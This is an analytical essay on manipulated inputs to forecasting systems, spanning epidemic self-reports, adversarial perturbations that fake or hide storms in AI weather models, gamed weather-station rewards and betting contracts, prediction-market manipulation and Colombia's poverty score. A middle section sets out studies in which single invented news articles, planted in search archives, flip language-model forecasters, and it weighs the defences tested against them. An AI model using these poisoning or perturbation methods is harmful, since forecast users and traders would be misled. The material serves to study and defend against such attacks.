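To forecast an epidemic, health authorities may have to ask people whether they are vaccinated or wear masks, and people may lie to avoid a penalty or keep access to their workplace. *Adversarial Data Modeling in Epidemiology* (Su, Das and colleagues, 2026) cites a study in Kenya in which only 12% of people said they did not wear masks, while observers found that nearly 90% did not.

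Su and colleagues model this as a signalling game, in which one side reports something the other cannot see and the other decides how far to believe it. The authority in the model has one reliable source, the number of people in hospital. It works out how likely each type of behaviour is, given what someone reports:

probability of behaviour θ after report m ∝ P(m | θ) × P(θ) × exp(−λD(θ))

The first term is how often people with behaviour θ give that report, and the second is how common the behaviour is. D(θ) measures how badly the behaviour would fit the hospital figures, and λ determines how much a bad fit counts. If everyone claims to wear a mask but the hospitals keep filling up, the authority gives the claims less weight. Like Cavallo, the authority checks a doubtful source against one that is harder to manipulate.

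Su and colleagues simulated 10,000 people for 26 weeks; they did not observe how people lied to a real authority, and they present their work as a framework for studying policies rather than a forecasting system. When few people were vaccinated or masked at the start, the authority controlled the epidemic by week 17 if everyone who answered told the truth and by week 24 if some lied. If everyone who broke the rules lied, it had not controlled the epidemic by week 26. When more people did either at the start, the authority controlled the epidemic after 5, 9 and 18 weeks respectively.

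They also tested the method on real American vaccination and hospital figures, to which they added simulated lies. When people's lies depended on their risk, the method cut the error in estimated vaccination by about 72% compared with the best alternative. When the lies were coordinated, it cut the error by about 21%. When the errors were random, it did about as well as simpler methods, and when the bias drifted over time, methods that took the reports at face value did better. The authority can learn to discount a stable pattern of lying, but a drifting pattern changes before the authority has learned it.

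## Weather forecasts and the instruments behind them

Weather forecasters usually have several measurements of the same conditions from different suppliers, and they have long rejected false readings by checking doubtful ones against nearby measurements. With AI models, they also have to worry about false readings that differ too little from the others to be rejected.

Several kinds of data supplier might want to distort a forecast. A power trader could profit from a wrong wind forecast, the owner of a private weather station might earn more for exaggerated readings, and a state could hide an approaching storm from a rival.

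### From observations to a forecast

The European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts, an intergovernmental organisation known as ECMWF, bases each forecast on around 60 million observations from satellites, planes, ships, buoys and ground stations. They leave gaps, but a model needs a value for temperature, wind, pressure and so on at every point on a global grid. The centre therefore combines the observations with its previous short-term forecast, a process called data assimilation. For a single value at one point, this works roughly as follows:

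starting value = forecast + w × (observation − forecast)

w = forecast error variance ÷ (forecast error variance + observation error variance)

If the short-term forecast is 10°C, a thermometer reads 12°C and the two are equally reliable, the thermometer's weight, w, is one half and the starting value is 11°C. If the thermometer's error variance is three times the forecast's, w is one quarter and the starting value is 10.5°C. Quality checks remove readings that are implausible or inconsistent with others nearby.

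A traditional model applies the laws of physics to this starting state. An AI model has learned from past weather how one state tends to follow another. ECMWF says its AI model, AIFS, learned mainly from reconstructions of the world's weather since 1979. *An update to ECMWF's machine-learned weather forecast model AIFS* (2025) reports that AIFS went into regular service in February 2025. Dance explains that both kinds of model still need data assimilation to give them a starting state.

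GenCast, an AI model from Google, takes the two most recent states of the atmosphere, predicts the state 12 hours later, and repeats the process using its own predictions. Each prediction begins with random noise, so repeated runs give different forecasts. The spread between them shows how uncertain the forecast is.

Satellites supply about 90% of the data assimilated into weather forecasting models. Of the nearly 100 weather satellites, American agencies operate 49, European agencies 14 and Chinese agencies 3. Other operators include India and Japan. National weather services run many of the ground stations, including those at airports.

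Many leading AI weather models are published. Google has released GenCast, and anyone can download the weights of ECMWF's AIFS. A satellite operator can therefore calculate how a change in the starting state would affect the forecast.

### Faking and hiding extreme weather

Imgrund, Eisenhofer and Rieck (2025), in *Adversarial Observations in Weather Forecasting*, examined what someone who controlled one satellite's data could do to GenCast's forecasts. They assumed this person had the model's weights and could add noise to the starting state. They limited the noise to 0.25% of the standard deviation of the background error, the usual gap between a short-term forecast and the starting state that follows it. They considered this a cautious estimate of one satellite's influence.

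The researchers chose 100 places at random from the world's 1,000 most populous urban centres, and a random time in 2022 for each. They then used recorded weather data to try to make GenCast predict extreme wind, heat or rain there two days ahead. A forecast counted as extreme if its departure from the seasonal average exceeded a 99th-percentile threshold.

| | Noise needed for an extreme forecast | Average change at the 0.25% limit | Chance of detection |
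|---|---|---|---|
| Wind speed | about 0.08% | +30.7 m/s (111 km/h) | 3.07% |
| Temperature | about 0.08% | +24.6°C | 2.96% |
| Rain over 12 hours | under 0.05% | +221 mm | 0.20% |

The detection figures apply to the smallest changes that produced an extreme forecast. The paper's abstract describes the attack as changing less than 0.1% of the measurements. That is misleading, because the simulated changes could cover the whole grid and only their size was limited.

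The researchers also hid real events by changing the data from two and a half days before each one peaked. In the altered forecasts, Cyclone Amphan, which struck South Asia in 2020, dropped its rain over the ocean and weakened before reaching land, and Hurricane Katrina, from 2005, no longer headed for New Orleans. Both forecasts looked plausible, but the one for the European heat wave of 2006 put temperatures around the North Sea implausibly low, at 5–10°C. Imgrund and colleagues think an attacker could avoid this by aiming for a particular temperature instead of the lowest possible one.

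The paper's detection test checked whether the data contained more noise than usual, and it assumed that the defender knew exactly how much to expect. No real forecaster knows this, so the test would do worse in practice. But it measured only the total amount of noise. A test that looked for suspicious patterns, or compared one operator's satellites with another's, might do better. The evidence is therefore too weak to support the paper's conclusion that statistical detection is not a viable defence.

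### What a real satellite operator would face

Imgrund and colleagues altered the forecast's starting state after assimilation, whereas a satellite operator controls only its own observations, which assimilation combines with everyone else's. The operator would probably have to choose its false readings before knowing what other instruments would report, and it would have to keep supplying them as new forecasts replaced old ones. The researchers suggest that repeated false readings could sometimes help the attacker, because each starting state depends partly on earlier ones and small changes could build up.

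The assimilation step may disappear. *GraphDOP* (2024) describes a model that forecasts directly from observations, and Pinnington (2026), in *Adding Land Variables to the AIFS and introduction to Direct Observation Prediction*, presents ECMWF's continuing work on this approach. An operator with the weights of such a model could calculate how each of its own readings affects the forecast.

Keeping the weights secret would make an attack much harder. An attacker without them might need at least 1,000 attempts to find changes that work, which would take about 500 days at one forecast every 12 hours. An operator that regularly receives the forecasts could instead train an imitation of the model, but this would also be slow. Secrecy therefore offers more protection here than for a credit score, which thousands of applicants can test at once. But secrecy would also have made the weakness harder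 for Imgrund and colleagues to find, and national weather services could not run or inspect the model without its weights.

Forecasters can also check for tampering by comparing an AI model's forecast with a physics-based one. Imgrund and colleagues point out that making this comparison only when the AI model predicts extreme weather would miss an attack that hides a storm. Disagreement between the models also does not prove tampering, because AI models sometimes predict extreme events earlier. ECMWF routinely runs both kinds of model, so it could compare them even when the AI model predicts no extreme weather. If the AI forecast moved a hurricane away from New Orleans and the physics-based forecast did not, someone could investigate. This works only if the false readings do not also mislead the physics-based model, which the experiments did not test because they targeted only GenCast.

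The researchers recommend delaying large-scale use of AI weather models until forecasters can fully trust their data sources. That seems too strict while physics-based models run alongside the AI models, but it would be more reasonable if forecasting centres switched off the physics-based models to save money. Centres could also use only trusted sources, but this would make everyday forecasts less accurate.

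### Paying private stations for useful data

Private stations can fill gaps between official ones, and some networks pay people to run them. WeatherXM, which has thousands of stations in more than 80 countries, bases its rewards on data quality and reliable reporting. A station on a street that already has several can therefore earn as much as the only one in a remote valley.

Ballandies, Chiu and Tessone (2026), in *Calibrating Attribution Proxies for Reward Allocation in Participatory Weather Sensing*, propose paying more for data that have more effect on an AI model's forecast. In simplified form, a station's score for each variable, such as temperature, is

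score = (reading − long-term average) × change in forecast per unit change in reading

The network adds up the absolute values of the scores for all variables and divides its budget in proportion to the totals. If a thermometer reads 5°C above average, and each extra degree there raises the temperature forecast for Zurich by 0.02°C, the score is 5 × 0.02 = 0.10. The owner can raise the score to 0.12 by reporting 6°C above average instead.

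The network calculates payments before anyone knows how accurate the forecast is, so the score rewards influence on the forecast even if that influence makes it worse. A simulation of 468 points in Europe tested how much owners could gain if up to five stations exaggerated their departures from the average by 10–50%.

Falsifying only the readings near the ground raised scores by just 0.3–4.6%, probably because the score also includes conditions higher up. If the network paid out $10,000 a month, the median station would earn $7.88, so even a 4.6% increase would bring its owner about 36 cents. The highest-paid station would earn $1,397 on average and could gain about $64.

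On average, the exaggeration did negligible harm to forecasts. But in rare cases with five dishonest stations, forecast errors rose by up to 38% in FourCastNet, one of the two AI models tested. The other, SFNO, had no such outliers.

Cheating was also easier to detect with SFNO than with FourCastNet. The best detector compared each station's score with its earlier scores and listed the five most suspicious stations. The list always included a dishonest station with SFNO, and did so in 58–83% of cases with FourCastNet, depending on the city and the type of forecast. Since the other four stations on the list can be honest, it is more useful for choosing which stations to inspect than for deciding whose payments to stop. Detectors that had no earlier data or other outside reference did little better than chance.

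Inventing a station would pay far better than exaggerating. Simulated cheats who submitted long-term averages instead of measurements kept 86–94% of an honest station's reward. At the best-paid location, that would be roughly $1,200 to $1,300 a month, with no need to own an instrument. The detectors designed to catch exaggeration missed the fake stations completely. Another detector, which looked for an unnatural lack of local variation, ranked a fake station among the five most suspicious 83% of the time when the forecasting model was SFNO.

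Ballandies and colleagues suggest requiring station owners to prove their identity or pay a deposit that they lose if they cheat. WeatherXM already requires its own hardware, which costs about $300–500. This requirement makes inventing a station more expensive but does not stop someone from putting a real one beside a warm wall.

The simulations used weather data on a grid instead of readings from real stations, and they left out owners who use the AI model to calculate which false readings pay best. Such owners could probably gain more than 4.6%.

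### One thermometer or many

Some payouts depend directly on a weather reading. Kalshi, an American exchange where people bet on future events, offers contracts on the day's highest temperature in cities such as New York. Claims Journal (2026) reports that farmers use Kalshi to insure themselves against heat waves, and that trading in its weather and climate contracts is on course to reach $1.1 billion a year.

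Suppose a contract pays out if one station records a high of at least 20°C, and the true high is 19°C. A holder who warms the thermometer by 1°C for a few minutes at the hottest time of day can collect the full payout. If the thermometer's reading has a 10% weight in the starting temperature of a regional forecast, the same tampering raises that starting temperature by only 0.1°C. Warming the thermometer by 5°C could raise the starting temperature by 0.5°C, but a quality check would probably reject the reading because nearby stations showed no such jump.

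The contract is also easy to manipulate because it uses the day's highest reading. A thermometer that reads 5°C too high for half an hour can raise the recorded high by 5°C, but it raises the day's average by only about 0.1°C. Because the contract pays all or nothing, a small change near the threshold can be worth the full amount. A small change would be worth less if payments rose gradually with temperature, as the payments in Nairobi did with phone use.

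Interfering with a single instrument can take as little as cotton, which officials in Xi'an stuffed into pollution monitors. One defence is to check the reading that decides a payout against other instruments. *Kalshi Teams Up With the Weather Co* (Gil, 2026) reports that Kalshi's New York temperature contract switched from National Weather Service data to data from The Weather Company, a private forecaster, on 14 August 2026. The Weather Company compares readings with nearby stations and weather models, and removes physically implausible ones. It has access to government observations and more than 400,000 personal stations.

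These checks should catch a sudden jump of 5°C, but they could easily miss a false reading 1°C too high, which may be enough to change a contract's outcome when the temperature is near a threshold. Kalshi could instead base its contracts on the median of several stations. With five stations, a cheat trying to raise the median by a given amount would usually have to tamper with at least three. But a regional median may be a poor guide to the temperature in a particular farmer's field.

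More instruments offer less protection against a supplier that owns many of them. If every source reports the same true value and one supplier adds a false amount to all its readings, the effect on a weighted average is

change in average = supplier's share of the weight × false amount

Someone who can falsify readings from only one station controls 10% of the weight when there are ten equally weighted stations, but only 0.1% when there are a thousand. A state that launches many of the new satellites can keep its share of the weight as their number grows. Its false readings can also agree with one another, so a check against neighbouring readings may miss them, most likely over oceans, where few ground stations could provide conflicting readings. If Imgrund and colleagues are right, the state would need to change the readings only very slightly.

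A state that tampered with the satellite readings it shares would risk spoiling its own forecasts unless it kept the true readings for itself. If other countries found out, they could stop using its satellite data. These are good reasons to think such tampering would be rare, but they might not deter a state at war.

To protect against this, a forecasting centre could repeat an important forecast, leaving out each operator's data in turn. If a predicted hurricane disappeared only when the centre left out data from one country's satellites, it would know which data to examine. Each repetition would need its own data assimilation, which takes time and computing power. Leaving out a large operator's honest data can also change a forecast substantially, so the result would justify an investigation but wouldn't prove tampering.

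## Language-model forecasters that read the news

A language model that forecasts from the news takes its data from anyone who can publish an article, and its operator will never have heard of most of these sources. Falsifying a weather reading, by contrast, requires control of an instrument. Companies mostly slant true reports, but someone who publishes an article can invent an event.

### From a question to a probability

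A language model learns from text written before a certain date, so it needs recent news to forecast next month's events. Lu and Zhang (2026), in *The Corroboration Illusion*, describe a typical system. The model turns the question into search queries, and a search program returns the articles that match best. The model rates each article for relevance and summarises the ones it keeps. It then reads the summaries and estimates a probability. Its estimates vary between attempts, so the system collects five and takes the median.

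The leading systems search more widely. In the AIA Forecaster, from the investment firm Bridgewater, ten agents (copies of a model that choose their own searches) each look for news and make a forecast. A supervisor, another copy with different instructions, looks for disagreements among the ten and runs up to three further searches. It replaces their average with its own forecast only if its confidence is high. A system from xAI, the maker of the Grok models, averages eight independent forecasts and has no supervisor.

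The best systems now seem to be about as accurate as the best people. The main test is the Forecasting Research Institute's ForecastBench. Epoch AI explains that its questions are about events that have not happened yet, so no model can have learned the answers in training. In July 2026, the institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that systems from Cassi AI, xAI and Google DeepMind were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters, people with outstanding forecasting records. On questions taken from prediction markets, Cassi's system ranked above the superforecasters' median. The comparison is rough because the institute last collected superforecasters' predictions in 2024 and extrapolates from them.

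In *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, Wilson (2026) reports on a more recent contest on the forecasting site Metaculus. Ten human professionals finished ahead of a team of the ten best bots, but the margin could easily be due to chance.

### One invented article

Zhang and Stadie (2026), in *One Fabrication Is Enough*, tested how a single false article affects such systems. They used 183 questions about share prices and 308 prediction-market questions about sports, politics and economic releases. For each question, a language model wrote a news report of an invented event that favoured one answer. The report contained no forecast and no instructions to the forecaster. They ran all the tests on private archives of real news and published none of the false articles.

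One article reported that regulators had fined Disney $2.5 billion. Without it, the Grok system forecast that Disney's shares would rise by 1.4% over five days. When the researchers added the article to the archive, the system's own search found it, and the forecast changed to a 2.4% fall.

To measure the effect of a false article the model had certainly read, Zhang and Stadie placed it at the top of the context of systems that search only once. Among forecasts that had originally disagreed with the article, 82% switched to its direction on the stock questions and 74% on the prediction-market questions. Rates for the models ranged from 73% to 97%. Rerunning the stock forecasts without a false article also reversed 17% of them, because many were close to zero to begin with.

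A genuine article in the same position changed the decision someone would make from the forecast about a third as often, in 22% of stock cases and 17% of market cases, compared with 64% and 52% for the invented one. The effect therefore does not come merely from adding a document. But this comparison does not establish that models give more weight to false news than to true news, because the researchers had not picked genuine articles that reported something equally dramatic about the question. A real $2.5 billion fine would presumably have moved the Disney forecast just as far.

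### When the systems search for themselves

An article can affect a forecast only if the forecaster finds it, so Zhang and Stadie also added each article to the archive and let the systems search normally. In the table, the first figure is how often the system found the article, and the second is the share of opposing forecasts that reversed.

| | Single search | AIA Forecaster | Grok system |
|---|---|---|---|
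| Stocks | 17%, 33% | 88%, 33% | 90%, 41% |
| Sports | 23%, 16% | 88%, 22% | 85%, 26% |
| Politics | 33%, 31% | 98%, 63% | 97%, 74% |
| Economic releases | 28%, 30% | 89%, 46% | 83%, 57% |

The wide searches that make the leading systems accurate also lead them to the false article about nine times in ten. They then follow it less often than a simple system does, mainly because each agent reads about 22 passages instead of five. On stocks, forecasts from the AIA Forecaster and the single search both reversed 33% of the time, but most of the single search's reversals came from the ordinary instability of small forecasts.

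Reading more widely protected the forecast with only some models. When the researchers placed the article in the AIA Forecaster's search results, it reversed 54% of opposing stock forecasts with three of the models and 96% with Grok 4.20.

Only 4–6% of the written explanations from single-search systems and individual agents questioned whether the event was real. The AIA supervisor noted in 29% of runs that only one report described the event or that other coverage did not mention it, but it was rarely confident enough to override the agents. It overrode them in 15 of the 180 runs where the system searched for itself, and 11 of those changes moved the forecast towards the false article.

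The models that Zhang and Stadie tested can rank news passages by how suspicious they look, but they have no good basis for deciding how many to reject. When shown one passage at a time, four of the models labelled 98% of the invented passages as fabricated, but also 46% of the genuine ones. When told that exactly one of five passages was false, the models picked the right one 94% of the time. The researchers' conclusion that the models cannot tell invented news from real news is therefore a little too strong.

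### Why average accuracy can hide the damage

On the stock questions, the single-search systems predicted the right direction 48% of the time without the false articles and 52% with them, so anyone monitoring overall accuracy would have seen nothing wrong. The articles' effect becomes visible when the questions are split by whether the invented article happened to favour the right answer.

| | Without the article | With the article |
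|---|---|---|
| Article favoured the right answer (96 questions) | 46% | 86% |
| Article favoured the wrong answer (87 questions) | 50% | 15% |

The article was right on about 52% of the questions, so the average with it is

0.52 × 86% + 0.48 × 15% ≈ 52%

In effect, the attacker's guesses have replaced the forecaster's own. Someone who wants to sell shares at an inflated price can choose which questions to attack, and the user loses money on those questions.

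This masking occurred only because the forecaster and the attacker both happened to be right about half the time, as one would expect with short-term share prices. If a forecaster that is normally right 80% of the time followed articles no more accurate than coin tosses, its accuracy would fall to about 50%, and its users would eventually notice. Zhang and Stadie's warning that accuracy is no longer a useful measure of harm therefore applies mainly to questions that are very hard to forecast, or to an attacker who targets so few questions that average accuracy barely changes.

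The effect was also weaker for events further in the future. On a set of ForecastBench stock questions, adding one article to the model's context reversed 72% of opposing forecasts for the next 7 days but 54% for the next 30 days.

### Two articles that contradict each other

Zhang and Stadie tried to make the models' forecasts useless by supplying one invented article for each side. They expected the models to hedge, just as a person who read two conflicting reports might decide to wait.

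For Texas Instruments, one article reported a huge supply contract with Apple and the other a government lawsuit over price-fixing. Without either article, the model forecast a 0.6% rise. With both, it forecast a 4.0% rise when the contract came first and a 6.5% fall when the lawsuit came first. Order usually mattered less. Across 41 questions, swapping the articles changed the share of forecasts that followed a given article by about 9 percentage points.

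Without false articles, 68% of the forecasts on these questions were too small to act on. That share fell to 31% with two contradictory false articles, about the same as with one. Of the models' 614 explanations, 83% mentioned the contradiction, but none hedged on the direction.

The instructions required the models to give a number, but that cannot be the whole explanation, because they could have given one near zero, as they usually did without the false articles. More likely, each invented event was bigger than anything in the real news, and a model that based its forecast on one of them predicted the large move it would cause. The AIA Forecaster cancelled some of these moves by averaging, but it still produced fewer cautious forecasts than it did without the false articles.

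Lu and Zhang recommend that a system report more uncertainty when its individual forecasts disagree, instead of taking the median. That would help here only if the individual forecasts favored different outcomes. An operator could make such disagreement more likely by shuffling the order of the articles between attempts.

### More articles on the same event

Lu and Zhang studied how the effect grows with the number of false articles. They used an archive of 17.4 million news articles and 500 ForecastBench questions whose answers were already known. Their three forecasters ran on small open models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. They counted a forecast as flipped if it crossed 50% towards the answer the false articles supported.

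With the basic forecaster, one false article flipped 56% of forecasts, three flipped 70%, five flipped 74% and ten flipped 89%. The average probability moved by 13 percentage points with one article and 27 with ten, so the nine extra articles together added about as much as the first. Five balanced articles on the same topics also flipped 30% of forecasts upwards, so the false content accounts for about 44 of the 74 percentage points. The researchers did not test a single balanced article, so a good deal of the 56% may be ordinary instability.

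Repetition works partly by crowding out real news. The false articles addressed the question so directly that the model rated their relevance 5.8 out of 6 on average, compared with 3.4 for genuine articles. A stricter version of the forecaster, which kept at most five articles instead of ten, made better forecasts in normal conditions, but false articles could flip its forecasts slightly more easily. On average, 3.7 of the five articles it kept were false.

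Zhang and Stadie got a different result with stronger models. One false article in the context reversed confident forecasts 76% of the time, and three did so equally often. Extra articles mattered only if they made the system more likely to find one of them. Near-copies barely did, because they competed for the same searches. The system was much more likely to find articles that covered the invented event from different angles. Lu and Zhang had also varied the angles of their articles. Neither group's systems checked whether the accounts came from independent sources.

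Labelling the same articles as coming from major news agencies or from obscure websites made practically no difference to the small models' forecasts.

These forecasters were inaccurate even before anyone attacked them. Lu and Zhang measured error with the Brier score, the average squared gap between the forecast probability and the outcome (1 if the event happened, 0 if it did not). The basic forecaster scored 0.250, the same as answering 50% to every question. Only 15% of the events happened, so answering 15% every time would have scored 0.127. The study alone is therefore weak evidence about the systems at the top of ForecastBench, but Zhang and Stadie's results suggest that better models have much the same weakness.

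Average scores can also be misleading. Articles favouring "yes" raised the basic forecaster's error from 0.250 to 0.451, while articles favouring "no" reduced it to 0.217, so an attacker who pushed every forecast towards "no" would have appeared to improve the system.

### Two defences and their price

Zhang and Stadie tested two ways to protect a forecaster. One was passage filtering, in which the model first discards any passage it judges to be fabricated. This cut reversals on the stock questions from 74% to 23%.

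The other defence splits the archive into eight parts, makes one forecast from each, and reports the median. A false article in one part can influence only one of the eight forecasts, so it barely moves the median. In a test, reversals fell from 82% when the article was available to all eight forecasts to 14% when it was in only one part.

Each defence failed on its own against a modified attack. Subtler falsehoods got past the filter, and attacks with more articles reached enough parts of the archive to move the median. Using both defences stopped these attacks at a small scale. At most 11% of forecasts reversed, close to the 9% that reversed when the system was simply run twice. A larger attack that exploited both weaknesses raised the figure to 18%. Zhang and Stadie count that as a failure of the combined defence under a rule they set in advance, but with only 42 questions the difference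 between 18% and 9% could be chance. Using both defences still seems well worthwhile during an attack.

Even when there was no attack, the defence discarded 39% of the genuine news and changed 29% of the decisions, compared with 9% when the unprotected system was simply run again. The share of forecasts too small to act on rose from 62% to 76%, and each forecast took 48 calls to a model. Zhang and Stadie found no measurable loss of accuracy from either defence alone, but the unprotected forecasts were already close to chance and had little accuracy to lose.

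A system that searches the open web cannot split the web into parts, as it could its own archive. It can still use the filter, but subtler falsehoods get past it.

Lu and Zhang got better results by separating the articles. Their system made one forecast from each article and took the median, which lowered the error in normal conditions from 0.250 to 0.222. With one false article among the rest, forecasts flipped no more often than they would from ordinary instability. With five, the false articles were often the majority, and 52% of forecasts flipped.

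Zhang and Stadie also tried accepting only the 2,000 most frequent publishers in the archive. This blocked all articles from unknown publishers without reducing accuracy, but it failed when articles carried a false publisher's name. Verifying the web address instead of relying on a label would make the filter harder to evade, but false stories could still get through in the paid press releases that many established outlets carry. Zhang and Stadie note that in 2021 a commercial wire service distributed a fake release about Walmart and the cryptocurrency Litecoin, and Litecoin rose about 30% before Walmart denied the story.

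A simple rule might help more than either group's filter. The AIA supervisor already notes when an event rests on one report, so the system could give that event less weight until a second, independent source confirms it. Zhang and Stadie suggest this but did not test it. The rule would slow the system's reaction to genuine scoops, which are often the most valuable news a forecaster can get.

### What secrecy would protect

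The attacker in both studies needs to know only the question. In Zhang and Stadie's tests, the model that wrote an article was never one of the models that made the forecasts. Lu and Zhang's articles, written by one small model, also worked on a forecaster built on a different model. Keeping the forecasters' weights, instructions and search method secret would not have stopped these attacks, but it would have seriously hindered someone trying to falsify GenCast's weather forecasts.

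Keeping the model secret might still prevent worse attacks. Someone with a copy of the forecaster could test drafts against it and keep the most effective, which attackers in neither study could do. But an operator who hides the model gives up outside scrutiny and remains exposed to the simplest attack. Hiding the question would give more protection. If a company privately asks whether a supplier will go bankrupt, outsiders have little idea which forecast to influence, but a public prediction market has to publish its questions.

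### From frozen archives to the live web

Zhang and Stadie rebuilt the AIA and Grok systems from published descriptions and replaced their web searches with archives of roughly 3,000 to 4,500 passages. A search can find a false article more easily in a small archive than on the web. Yet the search found the false article only 5% of the time on questions about whether a price would pass a certain level, because the archive held many genuine reports on them. But Lu and Zhang's search found 84% of their false articles among millions of others, although it covered only news from the 60 days before the forecast.

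A live system could also look for confirmation in sources outside a frozen archive. An agent that read about the Disney fine could check the regulator's website, and finding no announcement there would be a strong warning that the story might be false. It is unclear whether today's systems would run such a check, given how rarely the agents in the experiment expressed doubt.

Neither study documents a real campaign against a deployed forecaster. The Litecoin release shows that people publish false news to move prices, but its victims were traders. The studies show that the weakness is easy to exploit, but not how often anyone exploits it.

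### Moving a prediction-market price

Market prices offer a partial check on false news. In one of Lu and Zhang's examples, five invented articles raised the forecast probability that the cryptocurrency company Tether would become insolvent in 2025 from 15% to 95%. The market price implied a 9% chance, so a system that compared the two could have flagged the forecast.

Many AI forecasters rely heavily on market prices. ForecastBench supplies the current price with its market questions. *The Copier Line* (Dominus, August 2026), a pseudonymous analysis, found that 442 forecasters did worse than the price they were given and none clearly beat it. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* cites a correlation of 0.994 between GPT-4.5's forecasts and the prices it saw. Good Judgment sells human forecasts, so it has an interest in the comparison, but the figure comes from the Forecasting Research Institute.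 Anyone who can move the price can therefore shift such a model's forecasts without publishing anything for it to read.

Rasooly and Rozzi (2025), in *How manipulable are prediction markets?*, tried this on 817 markets on Manifold, a site where people bet with a play currency. They chose at random whether to raise a market's price by 5 percentage points, lower it by 5 or leave it alone. An automated dealer holds y "yes" shares and n "no" shares, and in the simplest case it sets prices by the rule

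price of yes = n ÷ (n + y), with n × y held constant

With 1,000 shares of each kind, the price is 50%. A bet of about 106 units raises n to 1,106 and lowers y to 905, so the price becomes 55%. Rasooly and Rozzi excluded any market that would have cost more than 200 units ($2 at the time) to move.

The bets created a gap of 10 percentage points between the markets they had pushed up and those they had pushed down. The gap shrank to 7.5 points after a week, 6.9 after 30 days and 5.6 after 60 days. Earlier research had suggested that traders quickly undo manipulation. In a racetrack experiment by Colin Camerer, for instance, the effect of random bets disappeared within about 20 minutes.

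Rasooly and Rozzi argue that the distortion persists partly because traders who see the price rise may suspect that someone else knows something, and so may not bet against it. Traders who disagree with the price also have limited money to push it back. Markets with more traders lost 33% of the distortion in a week, compared with 17% for markets with fewer. Markets whose question also appeared on Metaculus, which gave traders an outside estimate, lost 47%, compared with 23% for other markets, though that difference could be due to chance.

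These were small markets, with 27 traders on average, and traders could donate the play money to charity but not withdraw it. The researchers repeated the experiment on 110 Manifold markets that used a currency redeemable for dollars. An initial gap of 8 points narrowed over six days but was still visible each day. Nobody has run a comparable experiment on the largest markets. Rasooly and Rozzi suspect that distortions there might last even longer, because they cost more to undo and look better informed, but they also found that busier markets recover faster, which suggests the opposite.

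Smart, Mark and colleagues (2026), in *Manipulation in Prediction Markets*, simulated a market with 100 well-informed traders and one very rich trader with a fixed, mistaken view. Under simplifying assumptions, the price settles at a distance from the truth given by

price error = rich trader's share of the money × error in that trader's valuation

If the true probability is 50% and the rich trader acts as if it were 60%, controlling 40% of the money moves the price by 4 points. Smart and colleagues report that a trader needed about 40% of the money to distort the price noticeably, but that is not a general threshold. By the same formula, a trader with 10% of the money who acted as if the probability were 90% would also move the price by 4 points.

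The simulation measures time in rounds of trading, so its results do not show how many days a distortion would last. Distortions lasted longer when the other traders were slow to change their minds or when traders copied the market price very closely. Close copying could also make the price swing back and forth. AI forecasters that trade on these markets and base their estimates on the current price would be copying it in the same way. If enough of them did so, fewer traders would be willing to correct a manipulated price.

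## Keeping the model secret: Colombia's poverty score and the European courts

Hiding a language-model forecaster's weights does little against someone who plants false news, because that person needs to know only the question being forecast. Secrecy should protect a statistical score better, since a data supplier who knows the weights can see exactly which answers to change. In 1997 Colombia's government gave local officials the first formula for Sisbén, the score it uses to find poor households. It kept the formulas of the second and fourth versions secret.

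### A formula in the hands of local officials

Many Colombians work informally, so the government cannot look up their incomes. Sisbén estimates a family's long-term living conditions from facts an interviewer can record. In the first version, used from 1994 to 2003, a computer program calculated a score from 0 (poorest) to 100 using the answers to about two dozen questions on housing, utilities, schooling and family members. In towns and cities, a score of 47 or less qualified a family for subsidised health insurance.

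The national government supplied the questionnaire and the software, but each municipality ran its own interviews and processed the results. Mayors and their parties could gain votes if more families qualified. In *Manipulation of Social Program Eligibility*, Camacho and Conover (2010) looked for signs of manipulated scores in about 18 million urban records, which cover roughly 40% of Colombia's population.

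At first, many people thought that an interview was enough to qualify, and the number of interviews rose sharply before the mayoral elections of 1994 and 1997. Sometime after July 1997, the government explained the exact formula to municipal officials in a presentation and a pamphlet. From 1998, far more people scored just below the eligibility line than just above it. The table shows how much the percentage of people at each score dropped at the line.

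| Year of interview | Drop at 47, percentage points |
|---|---|
| 1996 | 0.08 |
| 1997 | 0.02 |
| 1998 | 0.87 |
| 1999 | 1.21 |
| 2001 | 1.68 |
| 2003 | 1.55 |

The figures for 1996 and 1997 are too small to distinguish from zero. The later figures are large, since an even spread of scores would put only about 1% of people at each point.

Camacho and Conover recalculated the scores from the recorded answers and got mostly the same results, including the drop at 47, so most of the cheating must have been in the answers, not in the final scores. In one municipality, 45,000 people from different neighbourhoods, all interviewed on the same day, had a score of 31. They had identical schooling, earnings and possessions, and the same supervisor had signed off on all of them. About 415,000 people overall had answers suspiciously similar to someone else's, and 97% of them were below the line.

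Officials could also make everyone look poorer at once. The software measured income in multiples of that year's minimum wage, which the person entering the data had to type in. Entering too high a wage lowered every family's recorded income. Records from 720 municipalities contain income discrepancies of the kind a wrong minimum wage would produce, though some may be honest mistakes.

An official who wants low scores can get them without the weights by recording that every family owns nothing. With the weights, he can change as few answers as possible and keep each record plausible, which fits the bunching of scores just below 47. The 45,000 identical records suggest that some officials did not take this care.

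The recession of 1999 cannot explain the drop. Camacho and Conover applied the formula to national household surveys from 1993, 1997 and 2003, in which nobody had a reason to lie, and found no drop at 47. The effect of the formula is harder to separate from that of public awareness. Around the same time, families were learning that they needed a low score and not just an interview, so mayors would have come under more pressure to lower scores anyway. Municipalities also had the software already and could have tested invented families on it.

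The link to elections is plausible but weaker. In the six months before an election, the drop was larger where the previous mayoral race had been closer, by 0.18 standard deviations for each standard deviation of closeness. A year before the election, the corresponding figure was 0.07, which could easily be chance. But the main estimate uses only 132 observations, and the two figures are not clearly different.

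Camacho and Conover roughly estimate that officials changed the scores of three million people, equal to about a third of the number who should have qualified. They put the cost at about 7% of the health and social security budget. They also note that some of these people may really have been poor. In those cases, officials were correcting the formula's mistakes.

### Whether secrecy worked

Sisbén II, which the government began introducing in 2003, had new variables and a secret formula. An April 2010 policy note from Universidad de los Andes reports that this version was harder to manipulate. This is the best evidence in favour of secrecy, but the note does not measure the drop at the eligibility line, and the government also made other changes at the same time. It removed income per person, which was easy to falsify, restricted interviews and new benefits during election campaigns, and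 set up a central database with more checks. Any of these changes could have reduced cheating without a secret formula.

Secrecy also did not stop all manipulation. The most important variable in Sisbén II was the official classification of the family's neighbourhood, and the note reports signs that people had manipulated it. Camacho and Conover cite a 2008 study by Bottia, Cardona and Medina that documents manipulation by individuals under the same version. The note recommends continually renewing the index as the most important defence, because politicians, interviewers and families learn to get around any fixed version. It says the law requires a review every three years. According to a timeline from CEPAL, the UN's economic commission for Latin America, Sisbén III dates from 2011 and Sisbén IV from 2020, so the third version lasted about nine years.

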